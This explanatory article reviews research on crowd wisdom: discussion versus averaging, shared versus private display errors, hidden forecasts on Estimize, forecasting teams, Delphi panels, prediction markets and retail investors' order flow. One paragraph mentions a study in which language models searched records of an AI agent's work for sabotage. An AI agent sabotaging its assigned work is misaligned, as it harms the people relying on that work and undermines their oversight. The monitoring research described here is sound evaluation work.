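The follow-up separates two ways of agreeing on a number. Suppose four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. They could combine these guesses, for example by taking the mean, which is 400. Or they could set the guesses aside and work out a new answer. If the tower is about as tall as a 100-storey building and each storey is 3.5 metres, it is about 350 metres tall (the correct height is 324). This kind of rough calculation, called a Fermi estimate, isn't limited to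 the range of the first guesses, so it could correct a mistake that everyone had made.

In the first study, 500 people worked in groups of four. Trained raters judged how far each conversation relied on combining guesses or on breaking down the problem. Groups that relied more on breaking down the problem were more accurate, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.20 with error). The two kinds of group had been equally accurate before they talked, so the difference wasn't due to better guessers choosing the better method.

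The second study randomly assigned 60 groups a method to use. Those told to break down the problem had lower errors (p = 0.039). The effect was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its standardised size ran from −0.09 to 0.61, so it could be anything from nothing to fairly large. Because every group received instructions, we can't tell how much of the difference came from one instruction lowering errors and how much from the other raising them.

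In the third study, 160 people were told to break down the problem, half of them working in groups and half alone. Both halves improved, but people in groups improved more. They also wrote more comments correcting a figure, such as "too much" or "too little", which fits the idea that people catch one another's mistakes. But they could also pool four sets of guesses, which people working alone couldn't. The test also measured the errors of individuals, not the error of the group's average.

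Sharing arguments can also hurt. *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds*, a theoretical study of groups that talk before voting, finds that discussion generally helps because people learn about evidence they lacked. But it sometimes makes the majority less accurate because evidence that many people have counts too heavily in the vote.

### Do language models benefit from talking?

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas repeated the procedure with language models in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (September 2026). They used three small, cheap models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models answered separately, then exchanged short messages in groups of three until they agreed. In most tasks, they then answered separately again.

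In one task, groups of three models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from each of 14 photographs. The jars held between 38 and 589 disks. The average of a group's first answers was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and its agreed answer by a factor of about 2.5. The error in the models' individual answers fell from a factor of about 3.0 before the discussion to 2.5 after it.

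In another condition, each model saw only the other two models' numbers and then revised its own. This also reduced error, but discussion reduced it more (p = 0.0014). Some of that advantage may have come from extra rounds, because a discussion could last for ten rounds while models that saw only numbers revised once. The messages also had a target length of about seven words, which left little room for argument.

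Discussion also beat simple averaging in three other tasks: judging papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, looking for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecasting results at the 2026 football World Cup. The sabotage result may overstate the benefit. The models gave low suspicion scores to all the harmless records, so the analysis covered only the 25 that contained sabotage, where anything that made the models more suspicious would count as an improvement. Discussion didn't noticeably raise suspicion of the harmless records, but these were easy to recognise, and harder ones might have produced false alarms.

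Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found no clear benefit from talking when all three members of a group were copies of the same model, either with the jars or with the conference papers. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had found something similar with larger models on 202 forecasting questions. Each model saw the forecasts and reasoning of two others, then revised its own. Groups of three different models reduced their error by about 4 per cent, while groups of copies didn't improve. The gain for different models was statistically clear only when all three had the same background information (p = 0.017). It was about as large when each had different information, but more variable (p = 0.18).

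Copies of the same model probably share most of their errors, so they can do little to correct one another. But mixed groups weren't always the most accurate. Google's model alone was more accurate than the mixed groups on the jars and the football, as was Anthropic's on the conference papers. An organiser who knew which model to trust would have done better to use it alone, but the best model changed from task to task, and Google's was the least accurate of the three at spotting sabotage.

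## When and in what form should forecasters see each other's answers?

An organiser can rarely choose how stubborn or biased a group's members are, but can usually decide what they see of each other's answers and when. Many websites show either the crowd's average or every individual answer. An average is easier to take in but hides disagreement. For example, the geometric mean of ten guesses is 1,000 whether all ten people say 1,000 or five say 100 and five say 10,000.

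### An average or the whole list?

*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) compared showing people individual answers with showing them only an average. The 216 participants, in 18 groups of twelve, each answered 42 questions, such as how many marbles a jar held or how many people live in Tokyo. After each answer, they saw information based on one to eleven answers from their group, then answered again. Six groups saw the answers sorted from low to high, six saw them in random order, and six saw only their geometric mean and how many answers it came from.

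People were more likely to change their answer when they saw the average than when they saw a list, and those who changed it moved further. When the display drew on several answers, they typically gave the group's geometric mean a weight of about 0.55 if they saw only the average, 0.45 with the sorted list and 0.38 with the unsorted one. Someone who had guessed 100 in a group with a geometric mean of 1,000 would therefore move to about 355, 282 or 240 respectively. Jayles and colleagues suggest that the lists made people more cautious by showing them how much the others disagreed.

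Individuals became more accurate by similar amounts in all three conditions. The group's median improved slightly when people saw the lists and not at all when they saw the average. This seems to be because people gave more weight to answers higher than their own, especially when they saw a list. Most people guess too low, so this moved their guesses closer to the truth. It would make guesses less accurate on a question where people guess too high.

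The study therefore gives little reason to prefer either display for accuracy. An organiser who shows an average must also choose which kind, because a few very large guesses can inflate an arithmetic mean, as they did in Zurich.

### Errors that one person sees and errors that everyone sees

Forecasters may also see a wrong figure, either because one of them misreads a colleague's answer or because the colleague mistypes it and everybody reads the same mistake. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Mohammad Salahshour and colleagues compared these two kinds of error in an online experiment with 600 people in groups of four.

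Members of each four-person group estimated the temperature of a room 25 times. The temperature stayed the same throughout the experiment and was between 50 and 250 on a scale with no named unit. Everyone saw a thermometer that was always right, but the researchers told them it might be noisy. From the second round on, they also saw the other three members' previous estimates. An exact answer earned 5 pence and an answer 10 or more degrees out earned nothing, but nobody learned how well they were doing.

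One set of groups saw each other's estimates as submitted. In the other two sets, the researchers added random errors of up to 5 degrees in either direction. Suppose Jo, Kim, Leo and Mia form a group and Leo submits 150. With separate errors, Jo might see 153, Kim 146 and Mia 151. With shared errors, the computer might store Leo's estimate as 154 and show that number to all three.

Write xⱼ for person j's estimate and N for the size of the group. The average of what person i sees is

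Σ(xⱼ + eᵢⱼ)/(N − 1) with separate errors, and

Σ(xⱼ + eⱼ)/(N − 1) with shared errors,

where both sums leave out person i. With separate errors, each error e depends on both the reader and the person who made the estimate. With shared errors, it depends only on the person who made the estimate, so different readers see the same errors. Jo's average contains the errors attached to Kim, Leo and Mia, while Kim's contains those attached to Jo, Leo and Mia. Two of the three are the same, so the errors in their averages have a correlation of 2/3, or (N − 2)/(N − 1) in a group of any size. With separate errors, Jo and Kim have no errors in common and the correlation is zero.

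Separate errors also cancel better across the group, because each round has twelve of them, compared with four when errors are shared. The typical error in what the group as a whole sees is about 0.9 degrees with separate errors and 1.6 degrees with shared ones.

Salahshour and colleagues counted a group as agreeing on a wrong value when its estimates were, on average, within 5 degrees of the group's mean and that mean was at least 5 degrees from the truth.

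| | No added errors | Separate errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that ever agreed on a wrong value | 53% | 49% | 54% |
| Share of rounds spent agreed on a wrong value | 16.2% | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| Weight people gave to others' estimates | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Groups with shared errors spent about twice as long in agreement on a wrong value as groups with separate errors (p = 0.016). They were no more likely to reach such agreement, but they stayed in it longer. People gave others' estimates about the same weight in both conditions, so the difference didn't come from a greater willingness to copy.

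The added errors were small, but they could have produced this effect by accumulating from round to round. If people moved halfway towards what they saw in every round and nothing moved their estimates back towards the thermometer reading, shared errors would typically shift a group's mean by about 4 degrees over the experiment, and separate errors by about 2. People's first estimates were already 14 to 18 degrees too low on average, probably because the higher readings seemed implausible for a room. Groups with separate errors happened to start a little closer to the truth, but the difference between the two conditions remained after the researchers adjusted for starting bias and temperature (p = 0.020).

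The evidence that shared errors did more harm than no added errors is weaker, since the difference between 21.7 and 16.2 per cent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Separate errors may even have helped. Groups that saw them were more likely than groups without added errors to abandon a wrong consensus, perhaps because slightly different information kept people adjusting their estimates.

The researchers also ran the task with groups of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini agents. Added errors made these models less confident, but they stayed much closer to the thermometer than people did, and shared errors did not consistently do extra harm. Both models are old, so these results may not hold for current ones.

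A crowd average on a website is also a shared record, so every reader sees the full error if the average is wrong. Showing each person a different random sample of answers might give some protection, though the experiment didn't test this.

### What happened when a website hid its forecasts

On many forecasting sites, people answer one after another and can see earlier forecasts. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied one such site, Estimize, where anyone can forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share. A third of the 2,516 users were financial professionals, and many of the others were students or worked in technology. Before making a forecast, users could open a page showing the site's consensus (the average of users' latest forecasts) and the individual forecasts behind it. Da and Huang had records of who opened the page.

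For the same earnings announcement, individual forecasts made after looking at the page were about 0.7 cents closer to the actual figure than those made without looking. The difference fell to about 0.3 cents when the researchers also allowed for differences between users.

The consensus showed the opposite pattern. For each of 2,127 announcements, Da and Huang averaged the forecasts people made after looking at others' forecasts and, separately, those they made without looking. The average of the forecasts made without looking was more accurate 59 per cent of the time. This comparison isn't quite fair, because only about 36 per cent of forecasts came after looking, so that average usually included fewer forecasts. People may also have looked because they knew less to begin with.

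Da and Huang also estimated how much people relied on their own information. Their figures imply that users who hadn't seen others' forecasts gave it about 1.7 times the weight that would have made their own forecasts most accurate, while users who had seen them gave it about 1.2 times that weight. Seeing others' forecasts reduced a kind of overconfidence that made individuals less accurate but helped the crowd, as it can in an information cascade.

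Both effects can occur together. Suppose ten people forecast in turn, each with independent, unbiased evidence that is typically off by 10. In the second row of the table, everyone after the first person gives equal weight to their own evidence and the average of the earlier forecasts.

| | Typical error of one forecast | Typical error of the average | First person's share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
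| Nobody sees earlier forecasts | 10 | 3.2 | 10% |
| Each person sees the average so far | 6.5 | 4.2 | 35% |
| Everyone forecasts blind, then adopts the average | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10% |

Seeing earlier forecasts makes individuals much more accurate, but it makes the average less accurate because every later forecast counts the first person's evidence again. The method in the last row avoids this by collecting all the evidence before anyone sees the average.

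In 2015 Estimize let Da and Huang run an experiment in which users did not choose whether they could see other users' forecasts. For randomly selected companies, randomly selected users saw a page that hid those forecasts but still showed the consensus of Wall Street analysts. The researchers paired each blind forecast with the one made closest in time by someone who could see everything, which gave them two crowds of equal size for each of 103 announcements.

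Individuals who could see other forecasts were again slightly more accurate, by about 0.2 cents, but the consensus of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the consensus of the others for 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, but a simple test puts the probability of at least 62 wins by chance at about 0.02. This is still reasonable evidence that hiding forecasts helped the consensus, but it is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

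After users made a blind forecast, the hidden information appeared and they could revise their forecast immediately. In a pilot with 13 companies, Da and Huang compared the average of the blind forecasts with the average after revisions. The blind average was more accurate for ten companies, less accurate for two and equal for one. Most of the differences were tiny, such as a hundredth of a cent for Apple. Across all 13 companies, both averages missed by about 22.9 cents per share, because the revised average was almost 3 cents closer for the drug company Gilead, which offset the blind average's small advantages on other companies.

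Estimize found the results convincing and began hiding other users' forecasts in November 2015. Before the experiment, its consensus had beaten the Wall Street consensus 57 per cent of the time. After the change, it did so 64 per cent of the time for the same companies. The improvement was smaller and less certain for announcements with more than 30 forecasts. Other things may also have changed on the site over those years, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

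Hiding forecasts also limits the influence of popular users. Da and Huang used Google's PageRank method to rank users by how often others viewed their forecasts. The most influential users were no more accurate than others, but when they forecast above the current consensus, the final consensus tended to rise. This rise made the consensus less accurate when these users were optimistic about a company whose share price was falling.

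### Why did forecasters in teams do better?

The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the project's first two years. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could update their estimates until the question closed.

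In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of others' forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities given to each outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 2, and a 50–50 forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The table shows the average scores of people who received no training in probability.

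| First year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Mellers and colleagues also adjusted for people choosing which questions to answer. Over all levels of training, team members did clearly better than people who only saw others' forecasts, who in turn did clearly better than people working alone.

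These are scores for individuals, and individuals on Estimize also did better when they could see other forecasts. The two studies would conflict only if teamwork had improved the crowd's combined forecast too. There is some evidence that it did. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* used data from the same project, and Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* reports that team forecasts were the most accurate once an algorithm had combined them. The algorithm gave more weight to people with good records, so this wasn't a test of a plain average like the one on Estimize.

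Teams may have avoided the problem seen on Estimize because members exchanged news articles, explained their reasoning and criticised one another's arguments. They could also tell each other their forecasts, but the website didn't systematically display them. A member who learned a relevant fact from teammates could improve their own forecast instead of copying someone else's, which would add nothing to the crowd. A mistake could also stay within one team, much as it could within one of the discussion groups in Buenos Aires, whereas everyone on Estimize could see the same page.

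*Compromising improves forecasting* (Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami, 2023) cites an estimate by Satopää and colleagues that about half the benefit of interaction comes from reducing random noise, a quarter from better information and a quarter from reducing bias. Averaging separate forecasts also removes much of the noise, so the crowd's main gain from interaction should come from better information and less bias, which averaging can't supply.

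Ferreiro and colleagues found, in 88 of the project's teams, that the average of the members' forecasts was more accurate than the individual forecasts. This doesn't show whether talking helped. A Brier score is a squared error, so by Page's theorem the average forecast can't score worse than the members do on average, whether or not they talk.

The benefit of teamwork is also less certain than the table suggests. Teams received extra training in how to work together, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of conversation. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the data with a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying ability. After controlling for other variables, it found that the effects of teamwork and training on ability were much smaller or absent, and in some cases reversed.

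That seriously challenges the claim that teams make people better forecasters, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that teams produce better forecasts, because an organiser may not care whether members became more able or simply put in more effort. Mellers and colleagues had checked whether team members did better only because they forecast later or updated more often, and the advantage remained.

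*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* analysed team members' conversations and found that more cooperative teams did better, as did teams that reasoned more explicitly about probabilities. Good forecasters may be more inclined to do both, so this doesn't show that encouraging either habit would improve a team.

### Answer first, then look

In the Delphi method, forecasters answer separately before they see a summary of each other's answers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s to question experts about military problems. A facilitator sends every panel member the same question, and they answer separately, usually with reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, typically the median, the range covered by the middle half of the answers, and the main arguments. The panel answers again, repeating the process for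 a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. The last median usually serves as the panel's forecast.

Because the answers are anonymous, panellists can't defer to a famous colleague, and they can change their minds without losing face. But they all read the same summary from the facilitator, so if it leaves out a good argument, nobody else will see it. As in the Zurich experiment, agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the group is right, so the first answers are worth keeping.

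A team that included University of Melbourne researchers used a related procedure, called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in the intelligence tournament. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes how participants in each group gave probabilities and justifications, shared materials, and rated and commented on the quality of one another's information. Unlike members of a traditional Delphi panel, they could respond to each other directly.

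Forecasting sites have adopted parts of this approach. In 2015, Estimize introduced a rule that users don't see others' forecasts until they have made their own. Metaculus, a site for forecasting world events and technology, has commonly hidden the crowd's forecast for a period after a question opens. This keeps the early forecasts separate, but people who arrive later can see the crowd's forecast before forming a view. The Estimize rule keeps everyone's first forecast separate, which fits the evidence that majorities can improve when people vote independently before seeing the tally.

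Neither rule keeps later updates independent. If a question stays open for months, first forecasts go out of date, and people who revise them have usually seen what the crowd thinks. An organiser could ask people to enter a fresh forecast before showing them the latest average. This would take more of their time, and they would still remember the previous average.

### When the crowd's forecast is a price

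It is hard to hide the forecast in a public prediction market, because people need to know the price to trade. In a typical market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60 per cent. The price is social information, like a share price, from which investors learn what others will pay for a company.

Suppose a trader's own research points to 80 per cent. Seeing a price of 60 cents, she may reasonably suspect that others know something she doesn't, and settle on 70 per cent. She stops buying when the price reaches 70 cents, so the price reflects only part of what she found. Her adjustment is sensible if the original price reflects many people's research. If it came from one early trader's hunch, she has given that hunch too much weight, and the next trader may give the new price too much weight in the same way.

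But markets have two advantages over a tally of votes. A price can move a little at a time, so it can reveal more than a choice between two options. And anyone who thinks the crowd is wrong can profit by trading against it, while someone who dissents in a vote usually gains nothing.

Comparisons with polls suggest that market prices are good forecasts but don't reflect everything traders know. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to a market, separate polls or team polls, and left out its best forecasters. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that the market price was more accurate than the simple average of the polls in both seasons. Team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for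 over- or underconfidence. Their advantage was greatest in the early stages of long-running questions.

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, where the same people both traded and stated their beliefs. Combining the stated beliefs with the price gave more accurate forecasts than the price alone, so the price didn't fully reflect what people knew. Perhaps they deferred to the price when they traded, but they may also have run out of money or thought the gap between the price and their own belief was too small to trade on.

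A 2025 field experiment by the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi comes closer to testing whether an uninformative price change can last. They made trades that pushed prices up or down at random in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that mainly uses play money. The effects faded but were still visible 60 days later. Prices were harder to shift for long in markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities.

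This resembles the false up votes that permanently raised the scores of online comments, but it is weaker evidence of herding. Some traders may have taken the new price as a sign that somebody knew something they didn't. Others may not have noticed it, or may not have thought it worth correcting. To separate copying from neglect, researchers would need to know what traders believed before they saw the price.

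## Do the orders of retail investors show a wise crowd?

A share price, like the price in a prediction market, comes from people betting money on what they think. Kelley and Tetlock (2013), in *How Wise Are Crowds?*, studied the orders of American retail investors, who are individuals trading with their own money. The shares these investors bought most heavily later did better than the ones they sold most heavily. This was surprising because many earlier studies had portrayed such investors as poorly informed and prone to costly mistakes.

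The figures below for this study come from Kelley and Tetlock's October 2011 draft and may differ from those in the published article, whose abstract reports the same main findings.

### Knowledge, payment or noise

Retail investors may know things that professionals don't because they work in an industry, live near a company or notice what customers like. In Columbia Business School's *The Wisdom of Retail Traders* (2012), Tetlock gives the example of physicists who understand microchips and buy shares in the chipmaker AMD before Wall Street analysts learn what they know. When the news comes out, the price rises and stays up.

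A second possibility is that retail investors earn money by trading with investors who need to trade quickly. Suppose a mutual fund has to sell its AMD shares because its clients want their money back. The sale pushes the price below what the shares are worth, and people who buy then can profit when the price recovers. Economists call this supplying liquidity. The buyers don't need to know anything about microchips, as long as they can tell that the fall had nothing to do with AMD's business.

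Or the investors may know nothing useful. If enough people buy a share on a hunch, they push its price above its real value. If they keep buying for several days, the price keeps rising, so their first orders seem to predict the rise. Once they stop, the price falls back. Economists call such people noise traders.

| If retail investors are mainly... | Returns after they buy | Does the gain last? | News after they buy | Price before they buy |
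|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Positive | Yes | Better than usual | No particular pattern |
| Supplying liquidity | Positive | Yes | No particular pattern | Falling |
| Trading on noise | Positive while the buying continues | No | No particular pattern | No particular pattern |

A rise in the weeks after retail buying fits all three ideas, so the other columns have to separate them.

The type of order is another clue to why someone is trading. A market order trades at once at the current price, while a limit order trades only at a stated price or better. Someone who expects good news about a $10 share tomorrow will probably pay $10 today. Someone hoping to buy from a hurried seller might offer $9.80 and wait. Kelley and Tetlock analysed the two types separately and counted a limit order as a market order if its price allowed it to trade immediately.

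### A third of America's retail trading

Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions, and each gave only a partial view of retail trading. Some used data from a single broker, and others used data only from the New York Stock Exchange, to which many brokers sent few of their customers' orders. Still others relied on the assumption that small trades came from individuals.

Kelley and Tetlock used the orders that dozens of brokers sent to two related firms that execute trades off the exchanges. The data run from 26 February 2003 to 31 December 2007 and identify which orders came from individuals. They include over 225 million executed orders worth $2.6 trillion, about 178 million of them market orders and 47 million limit orders. About 68 million more limit orders never traded. Kelley and Tetlock estimate that the data cover a third of all trading by Americans who manage their own investments.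 But these trades made up only 2.3 per cent of the total value traded in the shares of listed companies.

Outsiders can't easily check the results. *Retail Short Selling and Stock Prices* (Kelley and Tetlock, 2017), a later paper using the same data, discloses that the provider requires confidentiality and that Tetlock received access in 2010 as compensation for a research presentation.

For each share on each day, the researchers calculated the order imbalance, which is

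(shares bought − shares sold) / (shares bought + shares sold).

If retail investors bought 700 shares and sold 300, the imbalance is 400/1,000, or 0.4. It is 1 if they only bought, −1 if they only sold and 0 if they bought as many shares as they sold. Each share counts equally, so one person who buys 500 shares affects the imbalance as much as five people who buy 100 each.

The researchers included a share on any day it had at least five orders of the type they were studying, so a day's crowd could be very small. Imbalances were often extreme. On a typical day, the market-order imbalance was below −0.94 for 5% of shares and above 0.85 for another 5%.

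### Did the shares they bought do better?

Each day, Kelley and Tetlock compared about 2,700 shares to see whether those with a higher imbalance earned higher returns afterwards. They fitted an equation of the form

later return = a + b × imbalance + effects of past returns, company size and book-to-market ratio.

The last of these compares a company's value in its accounts with its value on the stock market. Including these terms matters because past returns, for example, help to predict future returns and also influence investors' orders. The coefficient b is the extra return that goes with a one-unit rise in imbalance, such as from balanced orders to only buying. The researchers estimated b separately for every day and averaged the estimates. Each estimate compares shares on the same day, so b does not measure whether investors buy before the whole market rises.

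The table shows the average value of b in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

| Trading days after the order | Market orders | All limit orders | Limit orders that traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 20.7 | 19.5 | 2.8 |
| 6 to 20 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| 21 to 60 | 8.7 | 1.0 | −6.7 |
| 61 to 240 | 14.6 | 30.1 | −2.3 |

A one-unit rise in imbalance predicted an extra return of 35.6 basis points for market orders and 29.8 for limit orders over the first 20 trading days, about a month. If retail investors used market orders to buy 700 shares of one company and sell 300, and did the reverse with another, the two companies' imbalances would differ by 0.8. The first company's shares would be expected to earn about 0.28 percentage points more over the month, or $28 on a $10,000 investment.

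Kelley and Tetlock estimate the gain from repeatedly buying the tenth of shares that retail investors bought most heavily and selling the tenth they sold most heavily. Before trading costs, it was about 8.0 per cent a year when shares were ranked by retail market orders and 7.1 per cent when ranked by limit orders.

The gains from market orders and from limit orders as a whole showed no sign of reversing within a year, which is evidence against the noise explanation. But the estimates for later months are imprecise. For market orders, the true figure for days 61 to 240 could plausibly be a loss of about 15 basis points, which would still leave roughly two thirds of the 44 basis points gained by day 60. A partial reversal is therefore possible, but a complete one is unlikely. The evidence is weaker for the limit orders that traded, because their small early gain had disappeared by the end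 of the year, although the later losses could easily be due to chance.

Retail investors' orders predicted returns mostly for small companies. Kelley and Tetlock's coefficients imply that a one-unit rise in market-order imbalance predicted an extra return of 29 basis points over the next week for the smallest fifth of companies, but roughly zero for the largest fifth. They note that analysts, reporters and professional investors follow large companies more closely, which leaves less for others to discover. But trades also move the prices of small companies more easily, so the difference doesn't by itself show that retail investors knew more about them.

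Buying also predicted returns at least twice as well as selling, possibly because investors with good news can buy any share, while most investors with bad news can sell only shares they already own.

### Market orders anticipated the news

If investors know something about a company, their orders should predict its news as well as its share price. Kelley and Tetlock tested this with 3.73 million news items from Dow Jones, including stories in the *Wall Street Journal*. They measured the tone of each company's news by the share of words that appeared in two lists of negative words, one general and one financial. They used only stories that mentioned at most two American companies, so that the words would mostly be about the right one.

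When retail investors had bought more of a company's shares with market orders, news about the company contained fewer negative words over the next month. The effect was tiny. The tone of news in days 6 to 20 differed by less than half of one per cent of its usual range between the most heavily sold tenth of shares and the most heavily bought tenth. But counting words is a crude way to measure news, and the day's share return predicted even less of the tone.

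Earnings give a clearer test. A company has a positive surprise when its quarterly earnings beat the median forecast of Wall Street analysts. The shares that retail investors had bought most heavily with market orders had 25.3 per cent higher odds of a positive surprise in the following week than those they had sold most heavily. If the heavily sold shares had a 50 per cent chance of a positive surprise, the heavily bought shares would have a chance of about 56 per cent.

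Limit orders were of little use for predicting the tone of news or earnings surprises. This makes it hard to explain the result for market orders as pure noise, since people who buy on a hunch have no reason to be right about unannounced earnings. Temporary price pressure could raise a share's price without raising the company's profits.

Retail investors may still not have discovered anything that wasn't already public. They also tended to sell with market orders after negative news, and negative news often follows other negative news. Kelley and Tetlock controlled for the tone of news over the previous month, but a crude measure of tone can't capture everything investors might have learned from earlier stories. Some of the crowd's apparent knowledge could have come from published news that prices didn't yet fully reflect.

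### Limit orders gained from rebounds

People placing limit orders offered to buy after prices fell and to sell after prices rose, as the liquidity explanation predicts. On average, the price had moved about 41 basis points in the opposite direction to their order between the previous day's close and the time they submitted it. For market orders, the figure was only about 1 basis point.

The researchers then repeated their analysis without controlling for past returns, so that any profit from ordinary rebounds would count. The predicted gain over the next week rose by 26 per cent for all limit orders and almost quadrupled for those that were filled, but fell by 4 per cent for market orders. Limit orders also predicted returns better in shares whose prices tended to bounce back, and went against price moves more strongly on days without news.

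Limit orders still predicted returns after the researchers had accounted for past price changes, so there must be more to them than buying whatever has fallen. Kelley and Tetlock suggest that some investors could recognise when a price move was temporary, which would be knowledge about other traders rather than about companies.

Yet the investors earned much less than their orders predicted. Someone who offers $9.80 for a $10 share gets it only if the price falls to $9.80. If the price rises instead, they were right about the share but don't own it. If it falls because of bad news, they buy from someone who knows more. On the day of the order, prices moved an average of 34 basis points against investors whose limit orders traded. Over the next 20 days, the orders that traded predicted a gain of only 5.8 basis points, compared with 29.8 for all limit orders. These investors' buying also tended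 to come before worse news.

### Could the orders have pushed prices up?

The absence of a reversal doesn't completely rule out noise, since buying pressure might last a long time. Kelley and Tetlock therefore looked at shares for which heavy retail buying one day was usually followed by heavy buying the next. If the predicted returns came from continued pressure, they should be larger for these shares.

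Over the first week, order imbalances predicted returns more strongly for shares whose imbalances were more persistent. For mid-sized companies, a one-unit rise in market-order imbalance predicted about 18 basis points of extra return in the fifth of shares with the most persistent imbalances and 10 in the fifth with the least. There was no such difference in days 6 to 20. After correcting for errors in measuring persistence, it could explain an estimated 53 per cent of the predictability over a week and 26 per cent over a month.

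They stress how much this leaves unexplained, but half of the first week's effect is a lot, so buying pressure may well have contributed. Still, people with real information may also take several days to act on it, so persistent buying isn't necessarily noise.

### Was this an unusual crowd?

Brokers choose where to send their customers' orders, which could bias the sample. A broker can profit by taking the other side of a customer's trade, as long as the customer doesn't know more than the broker. If brokers kept the uninformed orders and sent the informed ones elsewhere, the two firms in the study would receive orders only from the best-informed part of the crowd.

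Kelley and Tetlock tested this by comparing shares where brokers kept many orders with shares where they kept few. If brokers passed on only the well-informed orders, the orders that reached the two firms should have been most informative where brokers kept the most. They tended to be less informative there. The predictability was also slightly stronger in shares where the data covered more of retail trading. Both results suggest that selective routing didn't create the effect.

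Customers of different brokers differed considerably. When the researchers analysed 73 brokers separately, a one-unit rise in market-order imbalance predicted stock returns 13 basis points higher over the next week for a broker near the top of the range and 6 lower for one near the bottom, though the negative figure wasn't statistically significant. An earlier study of one broker's customers could have reached a very different conclusion depending on the broker.

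The crowd may also have changed over time through what Tetlock, in Columbia Business School's announcement, calls "survival of the fittest". Investors who held internet shares in 2000 lost about 80 per cent of their money over the next two years, and many of the least skilled may then have stopped trading. Individuals' direct ownership of American shares fell from 36.2 per cent in 2000 to 21.5 per cent in 2007.

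In support of this, Kelley and Tetlock found that retail orders predicted returns better when the market had done badly over the previous three years. But their data cover less than five years, which contain very few separate three-year periods, so this result is only suggestive. The crowd may also have kept changing. Ardia, Aymard and Cenesizoglu (2024), in *Revisiting Boehmer et al. (2021)*, report that a similar pattern from 2010–2015 weakened significantly in 2016–2021.

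### How can the crowd be right while most of its members lose?

Trading costs take much of the gain. Buyers pay slightly more for a share than sellers receive, and half of this gap averaged 18.4 basis points for retail market orders. Buying and later selling therefore cost about 37 basis points. After this cost, an investor who earned the gain from a one-unit rise in imbalance would roughly break even by selling after 20 days, and would be 7 basis points ahead after 60 days and 22 ahead after 240 days.

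This calculation leaves out the 12 basis points that prices typically moved in the investor's favour before the close on the first day. It also leaves out commissions, which at $10 each way would cost 17 basis points on the average trade of $11,566, more than the first day's gain. Frequent traders pay these costs repeatedly. Individual investors in Taiwan trailed the market by 3.8 per cent a year between 1995 and 1999, according to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research website. Commissions and transaction taxes accounted for about two thirds of the shortfall, and losses on the trades themselves for only 27 per cent.

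The crowd's orders can also be informative when most of its members know nothing, so costs aren't the whole explanation. Suppose 100 people know whether a share is about to rise or fall by 1 per cent, and another 1,000 toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. Everyone trades the same amount and pays 0.4 per cent in costs. The informed people make 0.6 per cent on each trade. The others make 0.6 per cent when they are right and lose 1.4 per cent when they are wrong, an average loss of 0.4 per cent. After enough trades, nearly all of the 1,000 will have lost money. Yet their coin tosses mostly cancel out, so the crowd's order imbalance matches the direction of the price move about 99.9 per cent of the time.

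Kelley and Tetlock offer much the same explanation. A sophisticated group may trade on real information while another group wastes money on trades that usually offset one another. In their 2017 paper, they identified retail short sellers as a likely part of the sophisticated group. These investors sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Short sales made up only about 5.5 per cent of the value traded, but the shares that these investors shorted most went on to do badly. Their orders were most informative about shares that other retail investors had been buying heavily, which suggests that some retail investors noticed when others were too enthusiastic.

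Investors' results also depend on how much money they put into each company. The main regressions don't capture this because they count every company equally, whether investors put in $10,000 or $10 million. For example, retail investors might buy $1 million of each of nine quiet shares, which then rise by 0.5 per cent, and $20 million of one exciting share, which falls by 3 per cent. The average share they bought would have risen by 0.15 per cent, but they would have lost $555,000.

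Barber, Lin and Odean (2023), in *Resolving a Paradox*, measured the returns from buying the shares with the highest retail imbalances (purchases relative to sales) and selling those with the lowest. This strategy lost 14.8 per cent a year among shares that retail investors were trading heavily, but made 6.6 per cent a year among other shares. Retail investors concentrated their purchases on shares that had attracted a lot of attention and then did badly.

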